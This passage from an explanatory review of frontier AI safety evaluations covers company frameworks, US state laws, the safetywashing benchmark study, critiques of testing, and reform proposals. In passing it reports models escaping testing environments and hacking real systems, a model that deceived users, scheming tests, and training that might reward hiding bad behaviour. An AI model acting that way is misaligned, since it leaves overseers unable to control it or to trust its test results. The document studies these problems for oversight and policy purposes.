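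Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

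The percentages depend on the standard the researchers chose and on some subjective scoring. Low scores are unsurprising in a field much younger than aviation. More importantly, Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of a company doing more than its framework requires.

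### What the law requires

Three US states have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish frameworks, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

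Duties to publish, report and undergo audits make it harder for a company to hide what it does, but they don't require it to act on test results. A duty to act would forbid a developer to release a model with a given capability without suitable safeguards. An audit can't make up for the lack of such a duty if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review of this kind about once a year, which doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were good.

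SB 53 comes closest to a duty to act through its penalties. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but they still choose what to commit to. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can release the model without violating it. The law could even encourage such wording. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so its more ambitious voluntary goals may be harder to enforce.

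The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just large enough for New York's law to apply, and that law has the same $1 million limit for a first violation. Bad publicity or a lost contract could easily cost more.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risks are now clear enough for governments to regulate AI models like aircraft, with mandatory technical testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Under such a law, a developer could not decide on its own to change what happens after a bad test result.

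The US government has already stopped a model without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban, a much stronger response than a fine, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Outsiders therefore could not see what evidence it rested on or which test results would lead to another order, so developers could not prepare for one.

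### What companies would have done without the tests

The evaluations' effect on the release of GPT-6 Astra can't be measured against a control group, as in an uplift study, because nobody can repeat the release without them. The decisions of 2026 also had other possible causes. Johnson reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Incidents like these could have made the companies more cautious even if formal test scores had been reassuring. Anthropic also hoped that its delay would encourage other companies to call for a wider halt, so the classifiers may not have been its only reason for the delay.

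The order of events gives some indication of how much the tests mattered. Anthropic was preparing safeguards before Opus 4, so it might have used them even without testing that model. OpenAI had a launch date in mind for GPT-6.1 Astra and abandoned that date after testing, so the results probably affected its decision. But even without the tests, employees might have noticed in ordinary use that the model ignored instructions and deceived people.

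Public cases are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to announce their precautions but little reason to announce that they went ahead despite a worrying result. This makes tests look more influential than they are. A smaller bias makes them look less influential, because a developer may retrain a model after a bad early result without telling anyone.

Finally, a changed decision does not always reduce harm. Anthropic's six-week delay reduces harm only if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards, or if others use it to fix weaknesses that the model could have exploited.

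## Whether evaluation can do harm, and how it could be made more useful

Critics worry that some tests leave people less safe than they would have been without any, though an inaccurate test does little damage if nobody relies on it. Mckernon and Shovelain, in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, an early post for the research group Convergence Analysis, list six ways this could happen, including overconfidence, teaching models to deceive, and creating dangerous systems in order to test them. Other critics add that evaluation takes money and people away from better work. There is some evidence that tests create false assurance and that testing itself can be dangerous, but only argument supports the claim that evaluation diverts effort.

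### False assurance

People often take more risks when they feel protected. Mckernon and Shovelain argue that certifying AI systems could reduce safety overall, because developers might release certified systems with fewer safeguards than they otherwise would. Companies would also have a reason to choose quick, lenient tests, because a pass wins customers' trust. Most people knew the tests were weak when Mckernon and Shovelain wrote, so the two expected overconfidence to become serious only if the tests' reputation improved faster than the tests did.

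Mukobi gives no example of a developer that dropped a precaution because of a reassuring result, which is the evidence this argument most needs. Later, in 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out danger, which partly counts against the argument.

Published test reports can still reassure readers more than they should. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. nostalgebraist doubted that the model was deceptive, but the card contributed little to that view, because a company that had released a deceptive model after inadequate checks might have published much the same document. This is one reader's judgement, but the reasoning applies to any safety report, since a result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false.

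Benchmarks can also give false assurance if officials use them to check for dangers they don't cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in well-known public benchmarks by the capability they test. It found 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, five on autonomy, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Its conclusion that developers are "flying blind" goes too far, since the largest developers run separate tests for several of these abilities. The finding is a better argument against using general benchmarks to judge whether a company complies with European AI law.

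### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on misleading safety scores. Mukobi was one of its 12 authors. The paper examines whether benchmarks that researchers call safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress in safety.

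The researchers first gave each model a single score for general ability. They collected results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark's results to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that varies most between models, and took that sum as each model's capabilities score. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the main analysis.

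Next they arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This statistic compares how two measures rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers called correlations below 40% low.

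| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
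| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge relevant to weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked general ability. The formula used to score a benchmark can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. When they measured calibration by its root mean square error, the correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. When they used the Brier score, a common alternative, it was 95.5%. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

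Developers do report misleading scores of this kind. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind presented results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, although scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with general ability and the benchmark's designers included it only for comparison.

On tests of weapons knowledge, by contrast, stronger models get worse safety scores. A developer therefore can't improve the score just by building a stronger model, and the researchers judged these tests not prone to safetywashing. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, they add that they were not analysing diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The study is therefore good evidence against many safety benchmarks but not against dangerous-capability evaluations. It does suggest another limitation of the cheapest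 of these evaluations, multiple-choice tests. If general ability largely predicts how models rank on weapons knowledge, such a test adds little to what ordinary benchmarks already show.

A commenter on the post objected that the correlations describe the models released so far more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow.

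### Tests that create or expose dangerous abilities

To measure how well a model can do something dangerous, evaluators have to help it do that thing well. The tools that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests would also have helped an attacker. For this reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, although companies and countries may both gain from telling others that a new system could help criminals.

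Developers can also use a test as a target. Mckernon and Shovelain cite the worry that people who study how a model might deceive or seek power will find ways to make it more capable. *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* includes a similar complaint that one test developer seemed to be "just feeding evals to capabilities labs". Nobody has measured how much this speeds up AI development. The effect is probably small for commercially useful skills, because companies have reason to build tests for them anyway.

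Some tests require a model that refuses nothing, which a company may have to create specially. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* concedes that this adds a security risk. It proposes strong security and restricted access, but these are adequate only if the company can keep out the people most likely to steal the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that experts in 2024 thought determined states could steal the weights of leading models.

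Mckernon and Shovelain's most dramatic worry was that a model told to attempt an escape as a test might succeed. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies did escape internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. This is the strongest evidence that testing can be dangerous, though it doesn't show that skipping the tests would have been safer, since the same models might have caused similar trouble in ordinary use. Mckernon and Shovelain recommend learning as much as possible from cooperative models first, and testing a model's alignment before its capabilities.

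Mukobi also suggests that repeated tests could produce deceptive models, much as rising doses of an antibiotic produce resistant bacteria. If a developer retrains a model until it passes, the training may reward hiding bad behaviour as well as removing it. A single test of a finished model wouldn't have this effect. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training.

### Effort drawn from other safety work

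The LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the fullest case that evaluation displaces better work. It argues that outside evaluators can achieve little unless the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that work on evaluations has drawn attention and resources away from campaigning for such a law. It gives no figures for the money or staff involved, and doesn't show that the same people would otherwise have campaigned. Its author advises the campaign group ControlAI, which the post recommends to funders as an alternative.

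*What's the deal with evals* suggests, while calling it speculation, why funders might favour evaluation too much. A finished test is something concrete to point to, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing and a policy campaign may fail. The post also advises philanthropists not to pay for tests that AI companies would build anyway. This advice is more useful, because a funder can apply it to one project at a time.

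Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought evaluation and regulation help each other. Legislators can more easily require tests if competent testers and workable methods already exist. One commenter listed laws in Europe, South Korea and several US states, and believed evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. The post is right that few of these laws force a company to act on a bad result, but that may be a reason to campaign for stronger laws as well as running tests.

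The post also claims that no outside evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't refute this, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, but it weakens the broader claim that evaluation achieves little without a law compelling companies to act.

Mukobi also thinks the burden of proof should be on companies to show that their research won't cause human extinction, whereas evaluators let them proceed until somebody demonstrates a danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give this concern some support. They argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect certain risks, and note that calls for "evidence-based policy" were also common in earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. But evaluators did not create the current burden of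 proof. As a commenter pointed out, new products are generally legal until somebody persuades lawmakers to restrict them. The commenter's example was US drug makers, who did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster.

The complaint about independence is better supported. Companies decide when outside evaluators get access and what they may disclose. The post quotes METR's chief executive as saying that confidentiality agreements had left METR without formal authority to alert anyone to a concern. She would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight". Mukobi also reports hearing from insiders that they would lose access if they publicly criticised a company. Commenters were less persuaded by the post's list of evaluators who had worked at AI companies or shared a house with someone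 who ran one. They replied that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from industry. Companies' control over access is the more serious problem, because it could influence even an evaluator with no such ties.

### Incentives and the choice of tests

Some critics accept that evaluation can be useful and ask which tests are worth running. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, proposed four criteria in July 2024, shortly before Mukobi's paper appeared:

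- **Rigour.** Evaluators can measure the thing scientifically, with a test simple enough that onlookers can see it wasn't designed to produce a preferred result.
- **Signal across scales.** The test shows gradual improvement, so that it is informative for longer than the brief period when models are close to a pass mark.
- **A clearly worrying capability.** Most people already fear hacking and deception, whereas automated AI research alarms mainly those who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
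- **A useful response.** Somebody knows what action the result should lead to.

Ngo often saw proposals that failed all four criteria. He also worried that, because evaluation research is unusually easy to start, people may overlook how hard it is to do well. A commenter, Daniel_Eth, disputed the third criterion, arguing that many people dismiss AI catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction and would take it more seriously if they saw AI doing AI research.

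The second criterion can be compatible with if-then commitments, which need a threshold, because a company can measure an ability on a continuous scale and choose a point on that scale at which to act. The fourth is harder to satisfy. Ngo expected model releases, demonstrations and "warning shots" (alarming incidents that stop short of catastrophe) to drive action more than evaluations would. Ngo also advised designing a test either to produce insight or to persuade, since a test that tries to do both will probably do neither.

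Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* examines the politics of evaluation rather than its technical value. Leicht thinks evaluators benefit from dramatic results, which attract press and social media attention. Developers can benefit too, because a finding that a model is frighteningly good at hacking or planning also advertises its abilities. More careful findings about how often a model misbehaves get less attention, because a headline about misbehavior attracts nearly as much interest when the rate is 1% as when it is 50%.

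Such results also persuade few people who weren't already worried. If a model schemes after researchers prompt it to pursue a goal at all costs, readers can disagree about whether it showed a dangerous ability or just did what it was told. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes such a dispute. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said one set of findings showed that such tests use a flawed method "designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said most papers on scheming lacked basic rigour.

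Leicht's most important argument is that people learn to ignore tests if the results repeatedly have no consequences. If evaluators publish alarming findings about a model, but the company releases it anyway and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite that history when the next warning comes. Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was new and no government required a model to pass specific tests before release. Since then, the delays and cancellations of 2026 have provided some examples of results that had consequences, though voluntary ones.

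To avoid false alarms, Leicht wants each evaluation to end with a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to make clear whether the result concerns the current model or the direction of progress. The recommendation need not come from the evaluators. In *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, Holly Elmore similarly argues that findings about AI risk need recommendations, policies and enforcement attached, because no scientific result will replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replies there that evaluations also help experts understand what is happening, which doesn't depend on persuading legislators.

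Leicht also criticises funders who support both evaluators and the supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Leicht would separate evaluation from policy advocacy, so that evaluators sell a technical service and bodies with no stake in the industry decide when to order it.

### Proposals for reform

None of the works cited here describes Mukobi's own recommendations, so the proposals below are other people's. They address different doubts.

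Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to have outside experts review them. Development would have to stop if a test showed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. The proposal addresses false assurance because a low score alone would no longer count as evidence of safety. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer and ties test results to the decision to continue or stop development.

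The difficulty is the rule's strictness. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold with very high probability, but they say nobody yet knows how to justify some of them for systems that act on their own. Applied literally, the rule could halt development of the most advanced systems. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a government that wanted development to continue would be tempted to accept weak justifications, and the published list of assumptions could then become another source of false assurance.

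FAR.AI proposes reporting results with and without safeguards, which helps readers understand what a score means for misuse. In its chemistry tests, o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, so a report on knowledge alone would not have shown that GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Under the stricter of the paper's two illustrative limits, OpenAI would need better safeguards before deploying GPT-4o, whereas for o1 it could focus on preventing theft and malicious retraining.

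When FAR.AI reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, and Anthropic only on a version of Claude that seldom refused requests. FAR.AI wants companies to give approved government bodies the results for models without safeguards, and to let government testers use those models. Better information would help regulators that already have the power to act, but it wouldn't give that power to regulators that lack it.

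Reporting also has more basic gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into a standard record and flags missing information. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so outsiders usually had nothing to check a score against. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

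These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and reporting on dangerous capabilities may be better or worse. Fuller records would make it harder to mislead readers by leaving out inconvenient details, though they would not make a test more realistic. *Audit Cards* (2025) attributes the risk of misleading omissions partly to developers' interest in favourable results.

The framework behind *Evaluation Cards* also includes an evaluation's goals and its preregistration, a plan recorded before the test. A developer could state in these entries which decision the test will inform and which result would change it. That would meet Ngo's fourth criterion and address Mukobi's doubt about weak links to decisions. It would take little effort, and anyone could later see whether the developer had done what it said. The developer could still ignore its statement, but it would find it harder to claim that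 the result had never been relevant.

Even when a company's public reports are thorough, outsiders can't check what it keeps secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential material, including the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm if it is stolen or used internally. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. The proposal addresses the complaint about independence and some of the doubts about coverage.

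The proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. So even a good audit currently depends partly on the company's honesty.

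Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and preventing companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also want a body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors. This oversight is especially important because several contributors to the proposal work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the proposal. Leicht warned that opponents of regulation would use this kind of connection.
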